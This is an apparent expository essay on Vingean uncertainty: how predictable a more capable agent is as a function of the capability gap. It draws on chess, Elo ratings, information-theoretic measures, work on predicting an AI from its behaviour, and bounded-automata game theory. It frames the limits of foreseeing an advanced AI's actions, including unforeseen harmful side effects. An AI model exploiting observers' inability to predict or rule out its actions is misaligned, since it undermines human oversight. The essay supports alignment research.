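# How the unpredictability of a smarter agent depends on the size and domain of the capability gap

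## What it means for a smarter agent to be unpredictable

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take while being fairly sure that they will achieve its goal. For example, someone playing chess against a much better player can't predict the opponent's next move but can be fairly sure of losing. The idea is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and much of its theory comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Both mostly had in mind an agent far more capable than humans. It is much less clear what happens when the agent is only somewhat better than us, or better at some things and worse at others. The answer always depends on the predictor, the person, team or program trying to foresee what the agent will do, because a move that baffles a beginner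 may be obvious to a grandmaster.

Vinge encountered this problem when writing fiction. Arbital, an online encyclopedia that had many articles on alignment, reprints his account in *Vinge's Law*. He says he never wrote the "important" sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first amplified human. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep such characters offstage or show them as children, in disguise, or senile.

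In Yudkowsky's rephrasing, characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. The word "significantly" allows for characters who are somewhat smarter, and he lists ways to write them. An author can plant in an early chapter what the hero will need later, or choose only puzzles that the hero can solve. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. So an author with enough time can portray a character who thinks faster than the author does, but a character who thinks better is still very hard to write.

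Chess offers an example of the same problem that one can reason about exactly. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1996, as Boyd recounts in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, but in 1997 he became the first world champion to lose a match to a computer. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million possible moves a second, according to The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer*. Its programmers had necessarily given up the ability to intuit its exact moves, according to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*. They could predict the consequences of those moves better than the moves themselves, because they still knew the criterion by which it chose and knew that it would steer the game towards positions in which it had won.

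### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

It can seem incoherent to be confident about the result while being uncertain about the moves. If a forecaster has a probability for every move, those probabilities should determine the probability of each result, leaving no basis for any further confidence. A thought experiment on Arbital addresses this objection.

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down a probability for every legal move. Your probabilities can be well calibrated even if you know almost nothing about how it will play. If there are always 20 legal moves and you give each one 5%, your 5% guesses will come true 5% of the time in the long run. Now suppose you play RandomBlue instead, which draws each move at random from the probabilities you wrote down. You are equally uncertain about either opponent's next move, but you expect the game against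 Deep Blue to end much worse for you.

Suppose a game contains ten critical positions, each with only one move that doesn't lose, and you give that move a 70% probability each time. If Deep Blue's search finds the right move in each position, it plays all ten correctly. RandomBlue has a 70% chance of playing the right move each time, so it gets through all ten with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. The difference arises because your 30% doubt was about which move was best. Deep Blue resolves that doubt by searching, whereas RandomBlue picks a losing move 30% of the time.

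Arbital attributes the discrepancy to our lack of "logical omniscience", meaning that nobody can work out every consequence of what they already know. In chess, those consequences include the full tree of positions that follow from each move. You therefore can't calculate your belief about the result from your move probabilities, and must base it on knowing the goal of the search.

A surprising move should also lower your estimate of your chances if Deep Blue plays it, but raise it if RandomBlue does. Deep Blue plays whichever move it estimates to have the highest chance of winning. If it plays a move *z* that you thought unlikely, it rated *z* above every alternative, including your favourite, most likely because *z* has merits you missed. When RandomBlue plays *z*, it has randomly drawn a move you were right to think weak.

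Yudkowsky made the same point earlier in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), using Kasparov instead of a computer. A reader there objected that an opponent who moves at random also makes you surer of the result with every surprise. That is true, but you become surer that you will win. You can therefore distinguish skill from noise by whether the surprises lower or raise your estimate of your chance of winning.

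### How much the argument rules out

If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict all of its moves.

That reasoning requires a domain too complicated for perfect play and a predictor who works without machine aid. Both conditions appear in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*. A reader of the article questioned the second, asking whether a patient person could predict Deep Blue exactly by running its program by hand on paper. In principle they could, but it would take more time than anyone has. The objection shows that the predictor's time and tools matter to the comparison as much as the predictor's talent.

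Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument into a short proof by contradiction: a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict such a system's actions. This rules out perfect prediction but leaves open whether a person could be right 95% or 60% of the time. Yampolskiy himself allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

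A predictor can foresee most of a chess engine's moves and still play far worse than the engine. Suppose a predictor names the engine's move nine times out of ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of naming all forty moves of a game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. A typical game would have about four misses, which may be enough to lose it for someone playing the predicted moves.

RandomBlue's strength also depends on the skill of the forecaster whose probabilities it uses. Another reader of the 2008 post called Yudkowsky's randomized player "one point on a continuum" for this reason. With the invented numbers above, a forecaster who assigns the right move a probability of 99% instead of 70% produces a RandomBlue that survives all ten critical positions about nine times in ten. Several methods of scoring forecasts can measure this difference in skill.

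### Why the domain matters

No amount of intelligence makes a tic-tac-toe player surprising. People who know the basic strategies already play perfectly, so the best possible opponent can only draw against them. You might be unsure which of the equally good squares it will take, but its choice won't change the result.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. His example is a strong chess program facing a novice. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can easily contain it off the board, because it will not reach out and upset the pieces. The same agent can therefore be uncontainable for the same predictor in one domain and containable in another.

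Uncontainability requires a rich domain, one with too many possible strategies to search exhaustively and in which better ones keep being found. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* states the second condition in terms of computing power, saying that more of it must keep yielding improvements on the best known solution. Having many possible strategies isn't enough, because if a problem has one good answer hidden among countless equally useless ones, a much smarter agent may do no better than we do. In that case it has no clever strategy to surprise us with.

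Sources differ on whether chess is a rich domain. The Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* also requires that the known rules not let us easily put absolute limits on what can happen. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky therefore denies that "logical" chess, in a universe containing only the board and two players, is rich. He counts real chess as rich because a real player can also bribe the opponent or rearrange the pieces when nobody is looking. For predicting moves, the looser sense, without this requirement, is more useful because chess on the board is already far too large for anyone to search fully. The stricter sense matters when an agent might act outside the game. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player is containable only as long as it can't, in Yudkowsky's example, turn some transistors into a radio and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

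In strong uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the predictor lacks. Someone from the eleventh century who was asked how to cool a house might suggest running river water over nearby surfaces. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* explains that even if they saw the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they wouldn't expect it to work until somebody told them how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity drives a compressor. A chess novice, by contrast, knows all the rules and could in principle check why a surprising move wins.

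The strong form is more common in domains we understand less well. LessWrong contrasts human psychology, where people keep finding unexpected ways to influence each other, with chemistry, where we know the rules well enough to say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The air conditioner is an odd example of superior intelligence, because people in both centuries had much the same brains and differed by about a thousand years of accumulated knowledge. A capability gap here means how much better one agent performs than another in a stated domain, so it can come from either intelligence or knowledge.

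An agent can surprise us without being more competent than we are. Yudkowsky says a program may search a part of the space that humans handle badly while being less competent overall, and he thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. One old example is an evolutionary algorithm that produced a clock circuit by forming its transistors into a radio. We may also fail to predict an agent simply because we don't know its circumstances. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn but is sure they will arrive, and the friend needn't be any smarter than he is. A reader added that a thermostat behaves the same way, since you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The number of surprises is therefore poor evidence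 of a capability gap. We need to know whether the surprising moves turned out to be good and whether the predictor had all the information the agent had.

### Putting a number on the gap

Chess has an unusually good measure of how much better one player is than another. An Elo rating is a score of playing strength in which the difference between two players gives the expected result between them. The formula, as the website *FIDE Rating Calculator* states it, is

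E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

where E is the player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. A player who is 200 points stronger can expect 0.76, one who is 400 points stronger 0.91, and one who is 800 points stronger 0.99. Put differently, every 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. The curve is smooth, with no rating difference at which the stronger player suddenly becomes unbeatable.

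The official conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives slightly different expected scores: 0.76 for a 200-point gap, 0.92 for 400, and 1.0 for anything above 735. At large gaps, favourites can score less than the table predicts. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, reports a count by the statistician Jeff Sonas of 199 games in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000, a gap of more than 600 points. The favourites scored 192 points and their opponents 7, so the favourites took 96.5%, while FIDE's table predicts at least 98%.

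In Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a character defends using a single number to rate a chess player's whole style of play. The character imagines an arrow for every chess position, showing how much better one player's likely move is than the other's. Most but not all of the arrows point the same way, and the rating difference is roughly their sum. If that picture is right, a large gap can consist of many small advantages, and in some positions the weaker player's choice will be just as good.

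The rating difference doesn't measure how predictable the moves are. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any given position he would guess that either of them will play the move that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who wins. A much weaker player can therefore make identical forecasts of the next move for players of quite different skill. We can't work out from the Elo formula whether those forecasts are wrong more often for the stronger player, so that has to be checked against actual games.

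### Two views of a growing gap

One view is that unpredictability grows gradually with the capability gap. Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and predicted. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* also leans towards this view, arguing that experts can make sense of most moves by AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human, and that baffling moves are rare. If this view is right, a slightly smarter agent is slightly harder to predict, and a predictor can partly compensate with more time or better tools.

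The other view is that past some point, unpredictability becomes different in kind. Vinge held something like this view. In the passage about Campbell's letter, he wrote that a bright fellow like Mark Twain could predict television, but that such extrapolation is forever beyond a dog. In his 1993 essay on the technological singularity, which Yampolskiy quotes, he described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". The air conditioner example doesn't quite show that such a wall exists, since a person from the eleventh century could take physics lessons and then follow the blueprint, though a chimpanzee could not. LessWrong leaves open whether we would be more like that person or the chimpanzee when facing a superintelligence.

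Vinge's critics have mostly attacked a broader claim than the one discussed here, that a smarter agent's specific actions are unpredictable. Yampolskiy cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought one could predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and Michael Nielsen, who proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. These forecasts of results and limits could all be correct even if the actions in between were unpredictable, which would still be Vingean uncertainty.

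The two views have different observable consequences. If the gradual view is right, a predictor's accuracy should fall steadily as the gap widens, and extra time, tools or explanation should keep helping. If there is a difference in kind, accuracy should drop sharply at some point, beyond which the extra help should make no difference. Where that drop would occur also matters a great deal. The gap between a dog and Mark Twain is enormous, and an agent only a little better than the best humans might never come near a gap that large.

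## Ways to measure how unpredictable one agent is to another

To find out whether predictions get steadily worse as the capability gap grows or suddenly fail at some point, we need a way to score them. We can count how often the predictor names the right move, check how much probability it gave that move, measure how much worse off it is after planning for the wrong move, or score only its forecast of the result. These four measures can give very different results for the same prediction.

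In an invented example, a strong player has 30 legal moves, of which four (A, B, C and D) look serious. A novice and an expert each assign every move a probability, and a third forecaster, who knows only the rules, gives all 30 moves the same probability. The strong player then chooses D.

| Forecaster | A | B | C | D | Other 26 moves | Surprisal of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 4.32 bits |
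| Expert | 20% | 10% | 5% | 60% | 5% | 0.74 bits |
| Knows only the rules | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 4.91 bits |

### Guesses and probabilities

Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the predictor names the move the player makes. According to *Chessformer* (2026), it is the standard score for programs that try to play like humans. The expert's favourite, D, earns full credit, and the novice's, A, earns none. The score is easy to understand and works for people who can name a likely move but would struggle to assign probabilities to thirty moves.

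However, it counts only the predictor's first choice. The expert would get the same credit for giving D 25%, if no other move got more. The novice would get the same zero for ranking D second as for never considering it. In *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which adapts a chess model to individual players, the model's probabilities could have improved more than its accuracy shows. Similar tuning in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) raised average accuracy by only 0.5%, which the paper attributes partly to the measure's limitations.

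Low accuracy doesn't show that the player is smarter than the predictor. Amateurs don't always choose the same move in the same position, so even a perfect model of an amateur would score far below 100%. *Matilda* (2026) reports that Maia-3, a program that imitates human players, matches about 57% of human moves on one common test. The score also depends on which positions are included. Researchers commonly leave out the first ten half-moves and moves made under severe time pressure (*UniMaia*, 2026).

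If the predictor gave an event probability P, the event's surprisal is log₂(1/P) bits, so halving P adds one bit. The novice's 5% for D gives 4.32 bits, and the expert's 60% gives 0.74. On this move, everything the novice knows about chess beyond the rules lowered the surprisal by only 0.59 bits.

Cross-entropy is the average surprisal over many events. If an agent chooses each move m with probability p(m) and the predictor gave it q(m), then

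cross-entropy = Σ p(m) log₂(1/q(m)) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here H(p), the entropy of the agent's choices, comes from the agent's own randomness, and no predictor can remove it. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal caused by the predictor's mistakes. For a chess program that always plays the same move in the same position, H(p) is zero and all the surprisal comes from the predictor's ignorance. The two parts are hard to separate for human players because most positions after the opening occur only once, so nobody can see how often the player would have chosen each move.

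A predictor who gave D zero probability would get infinite surprisal. In chess, the predictor can avoid this by giving every legal move a little probability, but they can't list all the options of a cognitively uncontainable agent. They then have to reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", and the score may depend mostly on how much they reserve.

Surprisal is also high when an agent chooses between equally good options. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) discusses this problem in a study of models that predicted how people moved through on-screen mazes. In open areas, many routes to the exit were equally short, so even a good model had to split its probability between them and scored badly whichever one the person took. The paper also tries another formula, log(1 + P_max − P), where P_max is the probability of the option the predictor thought most likely. In the chess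 example, this makes the expert's surprise at D zero and the novice's about 0.54 bits. But the forecaster who knows only the rules also scores zero, because it gives every move the same probability, so the formula can't distinguish knowing that several moves are equally good from having no idea. If a chess engine can identify the equally good moves, a simpler fix is to count any of them as a match, as *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) does when comparing players' moves with an engine's.

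Yampolskiy suggests measuring an AI's unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, meaning how far an observation shifts the predictor's beliefs. Each toss of a fair coin has one bit of surprisal but no Bayesian surprise if you already know the coin is fair. According to *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), new observations change beliefs less as data accumulate, so the measure can overlook rare but important events. It also seems a poor fit for large capability gaps, because a novice who can't see why D is good may not change any belief and would then count as unsurprised.

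### The cost of a wrong guess

Unlike these scores, regret depends on how much the moves are worth. It is the value lost by relying on one option when a better one was available. Suppose the novice has the strong player's position and would have played A. If A and D both give an expected score of 0.7, the novice's regret is zero despite the 4.32 bits of surprisal. If D forces a win and A only draws, the surprisal is the same but the novice's regret is half a point.

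A small surprise can accompany an equally large loss. If a predictor gave A 51% and D 49%, the surprise when the strong player chooses D is only about one bit, but playing A instead still loses the same half point.

Chess engines usually measure value in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Losing 100 centipawns can turn a draw into a loss in a level position, but it changes almost nothing in an overwhelmingly winning one. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) therefore converts engine evaluations into win probabilities before comparing moves. Some newer engines already choose their moves by win probability, according to *Game Intelligence* (2023).

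A predictor who is right nine times in ten misses about four moves per game, and simulations suggest that so few moves could be decisive. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) simulated games in which one side could take only limited help from an engine. That side averaged about 0.84 or 0.91 points per game, depending on how the simulation rationed the help. Those figures are probably an upper limit for people, who convert advantages less reliably.

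It therefore makes sense to track both how often moves match and how large the errors are. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) explains how Kenneth Regan's anti-cheating system, which FIDE uses, does this. The system compares how often a player chooses the engine's top move with how often someone of that skill should, given how far the best move stands out from the alternatives. It makes a similar comparison for the total centipawn error.

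If the agent is an opponent, the predictor's regret is how much worse their prepared defence does than the best defence against what the agent actually did. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, give an example with three targets and one guard. The attacker values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the defender values all three equally. The best plan is for the guard to spend half the time at each of the first two. A defender who estimates the attacker's values at 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is badly wrong, especially about the third target, but still chooses this plan. A defender who estimates 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 is much closer, yet by my arithmetic would send the guard to the third target 6% of the time and cut the cover at each of the others to 47%.

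Perrault and colleagues found the same thing with human attackers. They used records of people playing the attacker in an earlier experiment to train two kinds of model, one to minimise cross-entropy and the other to maximise the defender's expected payoff. The second kind had 2–20% higher cross-entropy but gave better defences in most settings, although with eight targets the difference was only borderline statistically significant. In simulations, it made smaller errors about the targets that mattered most and larger errors about the rest. Its advantage there shrank as the training data grew, since a model that is accurate about every target is also accurate about the important ones. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) had earlier analysed why accurate prediction alone may not lead to the best defence.

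The remaining option is to score forecasts of the result. If the novice gives the strong player a 95% chance of winning and the strong player wins, the surprisal is 0.07 bits, compared with 4.32 bits for the move. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of high surprisal for moves and low surprisal for results. Yampolskiy cites a similar finding in physics by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who showed that the large-scale behaviour of some systems is predictable even though nobody can work out the details without simulating every step.

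You can accurately predict the result an agent will achieve without knowing how it will get there. Yampolskiy argues that most paths to a desirable state have bad side effects, so you could correctly predict that an agent will achieve its goal and still fail to foresee the damage it does along the way.

### Observers with limited computation

All of these scores depend on who is predicting. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build that into the definition. They start with a family V of models that the observer is able to use. For a chess novice, V might contain every method of guessing a move that a novice could carry out at the board. Each model f takes some side information x, such as the position, and gives a probability to each possible y, such as the next move. The predictive V-entropy is

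H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f\[x\](y)]

which is the lowest average surprisal that models in the family can achieve. Cross-entropy scores one forecaster, whereas V-entropy describes the best forecaster of a given kind, so an actual novice may do worse. V-information is the amount by which the side information helps:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

where ∅ means no side information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with intercepted messages. Suppose an opponent will make one of four equally likely moves and sends a friend an encrypted note saying which. Without the note, you face 2 bits of uncertainty about the move. The note's V-information is 2 bits if you can break the cipher and zero if you can't, because reading it then leaves you just as uncertain. Shannon's classical information theory corresponds to letting V contain every possible model, so if enough computation could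 break the cipher, the note's Shannon information is 2 bits whether or not you can break it.

Enlarging the family of models can't raise the V-entropy, because the observer can still use the old ones. So more time and better tools can't make the best available prediction worse, but they may not improve it much. V-entropy also depends on both the agent and the observer. Deep Blue's next move might have zero V-entropy for someone who can run an exact copy of the program and several bits for someone who can't. If the agent behaves randomly, subtracting the Shannon entropy from the V-entropy leaves only the part that comes from the observer's limits.

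V-entropy assumes that the observer has already found the best model in the family, so it doesn't show how much there was to learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, address this by counting the length of the model too. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they pick the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average surprisal that remains when you use it. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, the structure that this observer can learn. The remaining surprisal is the time-bounded entropy, which looks like noise to this observer whether or not it really is.

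Pseudorandom numbers show the difference between time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. A short program generates them, but an observer with limited time and no access to the seed can't tell them from true randomness. For that observer, they have nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on three cellular automata, which are rows of cells where a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'. The three rules are about equally simple to write down. The models saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly learned to predict rule 15 almost perfectly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as training went on. Rule 54 had the highest epiplexity of the three.

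This could matter a lot for the two views of a growing gap. Two strong players might at first be equally hard for a novice to predict, measured in bits per move, but one might follow patterns the novice can learn while the other relies on calculations the novice will never be able to make. Practice would help the novice predict only the first player. Tracking a learner's surprisal during training gives a rough way to tell the two cases apart. The area between the learning curve and its final level estimates the epiplexity, and the final level estimates the apparent noise. These estimates can change with the observer's resources. When Finzi and colleagues gave models the final position of a chess game before the moves instead of after them, the data became harder to predict but the models learned more structure. This difference disappeared when the models had little computing power.

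Access to an agent's code can also change how unpredictable the agent is to an observer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to investors, points out that an observer can have far less structure left to learn once they have the code that generates the data.

### Ruling actions out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer who has watched an agent in one setting can prove about what it will do in another. They call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out an action, the observer has to find an alternative that the agent would consider better under every world model consistent with the observed data.

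Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, and Z is a measure of blood pressure that can be 0 or 1.

| Patient type | Z | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | works |
| 2 | 0 | fails | works |
| 3 | 0 | works | fails |
| 4 | 1 | works | works |
| 5 | 0 | fails | fails |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a competent AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets the variable Z to 1 for everyone. According to one world model that fits the data, treatment 1 would then work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. According to another that fits equally well, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer doesn't know which model the AI has learned, so they can't tell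 which treatment it will choose.

Splitting the patients by Z shows how large the uncertainty is. The 40% who already had Z = 1 are types 1 and 4. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 for only one, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond with Z = 1, so they could shift the difference by up to 0.6 either way. The AI might therefore believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better. The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the whole range were above zero, for example if treatment 1 had the same advantage of 0.2 but only 10% of patients had Z = 0. With just two treatments, ruling one out would also make the AI strongly predictable.

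The AI is harder to predict when the observer knows less about the new setting. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but the observer knows nothing about how the AI interprets the change, the observer cannot rule out any action, however much past behaviour they have seen. Watching the AI in several different settings can narrow the range of actions the observer has to consider.

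These results rely on strong assumptions about competence. The AI must be "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of each action in the original setting. It must choose whatever its world model rates best, and the observer must be able to see what it is trying to maximise. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support for treating capable agents this way. It proves that agents with bounded regret across a wide enough range of tasks must have learned a world model, but only for environments that the agent can observe fully.

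Bellot and colleagues also relax each assumption. If the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the worst case for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the observed one in at least 90% of the cases where a patient is healthy, the worst case is −0.64. If the AI ignores small differences between options, the observer can rule out an action only when an alternative is better by some minimum margin.

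The observer in this theory can do any calculation and is uncertain only because the AI's beliefs are hidden. The theory therefore suits cases like the drive to the airport, where the passenger lacks only the driver's knowledge. V-entropy better suits cases like a novice facing a chess program.

### Matching the measure to the question

Regret is the most useful measure for defending against a plan, because it doesn't matter which of several attacks you expected if the same defence stops them all. If one action would be catastrophic, you want to be able to rule it out, which is a form of weak predictability. A low average surprisal doesn't guarantee this. For example, if you assign an agent a 99% chance of behaving normally on each occasion, and it does so 99 times and then does something disastrous, your average surprisal over the hundred occasions is only about 0.08 bits.

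A good way to decide whether to trust an adviser is to compare the results of following its advice with the results of following your own first choice, especially where the advice and your choice differ. The comparison should include side effects as well as whether the adviser achieved the stated goal. High move-matching accuracy is undesirable here, because an adviser adds nothing if you could foresee its every suggestion.

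If you only need to know who will win, you can score forecasts of the result and ignore the moves. Cross-entropy is the best measure of how unpredictability changes with the capability gap, when the same predictor predicts agents of different strengths in comparable positions. If people have named only one move instead of giving probabilities, move-matching accuracy is the fallback.

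## Mathematical results on how large a gap must be to matter

In a few mathematical models the capability gap is a variable, so we can work out how prediction changes as the gap grows. Most of these models use matching pennies, a game in which two players simultaneously choose heads or tails each round. One player, the matcher, wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, so the matcher's task is to predict the other player. Anyone who tosses a fair coin every round breaks even on average, even against a far more capable opponent. A capability gap can therefore matter only if something stops the weaker player from choosing at random.

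### Automata with limited memory

Game theorists often model that obstacle as a lack of memory. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and a table gives the next state for every move the opponent might make. The strategy "cooperate until the other player cheats, then cheat forever" needs two states. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can play it.

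An automaton with n states can repeat any cycle of n moves. Suppose you toss a coin 1,000 times and build a 1,000-state automaton that repeats the results as its moves. An opponent with unlimited memory could record the cycle during the first 1,000 rounds and win every round after that. But how large an automaton would the opponent need?

Let the smaller automaton have n states and the larger one Q(n), with Q(n) ≥ n. Each player may pick an automaton at random before the game, and the payoff is the long-run average per round. Ben-Porath proved that if

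ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n → ∞

then the value of the repeated game, the average payoff each side can guarantee, approaches the value of a single round. In matching pennies that value is zero, so the larger automaton gains nothing in the limit. Every polynomial meets this condition, which means that even n^10 states aren't enough. However, if Q(n) is above roughly e^(c·n·ln n) for a suitable constant c, the smaller player can guarantee only what it would get by announcing each move in advance. In matching pennies, that means losing practically every round.

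The random cycle shows why a polynomial advantage fails. When the cycle starts again, the larger automaton's current state is its only record of the earlier rounds. With a million states, it has only a million ways of playing the next 1,000 rounds. Each has about a 1 in 7 billion chance of matching 600 or more of 1,000 random tosses, so the chance that any of them does is at most about 1 in 7,000.

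An exponentially larger automaton can win by elimination. It plays perfectly against one candidate for the opponent's automaton until it loses a round, which rules that candidate out, and then moves on to another. In matching pennies, an opponent with n states has 2^n · n^(2n+1) candidates, or about 10^24 when n is 10. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives a method that needs fewer states. A strategy that never loses another round doesn't depend on how the opponent would behave after winning one. Ignoring that part of the opponent's table cuts the number of states needed to 2^n times a polynomial in n.

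The number of states the larger automaton needs can't fall much below 2^n. For example, there are 99 different cycles of ten moves, not counting rotations of the same cycle or cycles that repeat a shorter one. To beat all of them, the larger automaton needs a separate loop of at least ten states for each, or 990 states in total, close to 2^10.

These theorems are about a stronger player predicting a weaker one. The gap they require seems enormous, partly because they count states rather than bits of memory. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, so an automaton with 2^1000 states needs only 1,000 bits. A person could write the whole cycle on a sheet of paper. In bits, the memory required grows only in proportion to the length of the cycle.

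Whether the opponent knows the cycle matters more than how complex the cycle is. Makarov shows that n² states are enough if the larger automaton's designer knows everything about the smaller one except its starting state. Falniowski (2020), in *Entropy-Based Measure of Statistical Complexity of a Game Strategy*, proposes a measure of how much an observer must learn before a strategy becomes as predictable as it will ever be. For a strategy that repeats every p rounds, the measure is log p, or about 10 bits for a cycle of 1,000. That is enough for an observer who already knows the cycle to find their place in it, but one who doesn't know the cycle has to learn 1,000 bits.

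A partner with equally limited memory doesn't help an agent much against an opponent with far more memory. Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2015) found in *The complexity of interacting automata* that two coordinated automata, each with m states, together resemble in some respects a single automaton with about m log m states.

### Partial prediction

In the results so far, the larger automaton either gains nothing or wins nearly every round. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, examined the boundary between these outcomes. Suppose the smaller automaton has k states and the larger has m. Earlier work had shown that in matching pennies the larger one wins nearly every round when m is about 2.001^k. Neyman and Spencer proved that the same holds when m is about 1.999^k, so there is no sudden jump at 2^k.

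Their argument also limits how well the larger automaton can do with less memory. Let θ = log₂(m)/k, which is the larger automaton's memory in bits for each step of the cycle. For large k, the highest share of rounds s that it can be sure of matching satisfies

1 − H(s) ≤ θ

where H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability s. This gives the following limits.

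| Bits of memory per step (θ) | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 99% |
| 1 | 100% |

The same formula applies to lossy compression. A 500-bit copy of 1,000 coin tosses can get about 89% of them right, and a predictor with 500 bits of memory can't do better.

The limit rises smoothly, which fits the gradual view of unpredictability, but Neyman and Spencer left open whether the larger automaton can always reach that limit. They cite a conjecture that the value of the game changes continuously with θ except at one point at most, so even if the conjecture is right, the value could still jump once somewhere in the middle.

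### Rationing randomness

Another way to handicap a player is to limit their randomness directly. *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) does this using strategic entropy, which is the entropy of the sequence of play that a strategy produces against whichever opposing strategy makes that entropy largest. One player may use only γ bits per round on average, and the opponent has no limits.

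In the example, the limited player gets 2 points if the choices match and 0 otherwise, so the opponent has to predict the limited player's choice to avoid a match. A completely predictable player gets 0 per round, and one who tosses a fair coin gets 1. Suppose the limited player has half a bit of randomness per round. Spreading it evenly means using a coin that lands one way 89% of the time, which guarantees only 0.22 points per round. Tossing a fair coin in half the rounds and being completely predictable in the rest guarantees an average of 0.5.

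With the best use of the ration, the guaranteed payoff in this game equals γ, for γ up to one bit per round. In other games the graph of payoff against γ can bend, but Neyman and Okada prove that it is always continuous. Again the stronger side is predicting the weaker, and its advantage grows gradually as the weaker side has less randomness to use.

The result also shows how many rounds the stronger player needs to exploit the weaker one. A random choice among automata with c states contains at most about c log c bits of entropy, however long the game lasts, so the entropy per round approaches zero as the game gets longer. An unlimited opponent can fully exploit the automaton once the number of rounds is much larger than c log c. For 1,000 states, c log c is about 10,000. The weaker player can avoid being fully exploited if their memory is allowed to grow. According to *Growth of strategy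 sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (2009), this is possible even against an opponent who remembers everything, while the weaker player remembers only a vanishing fraction of the past.

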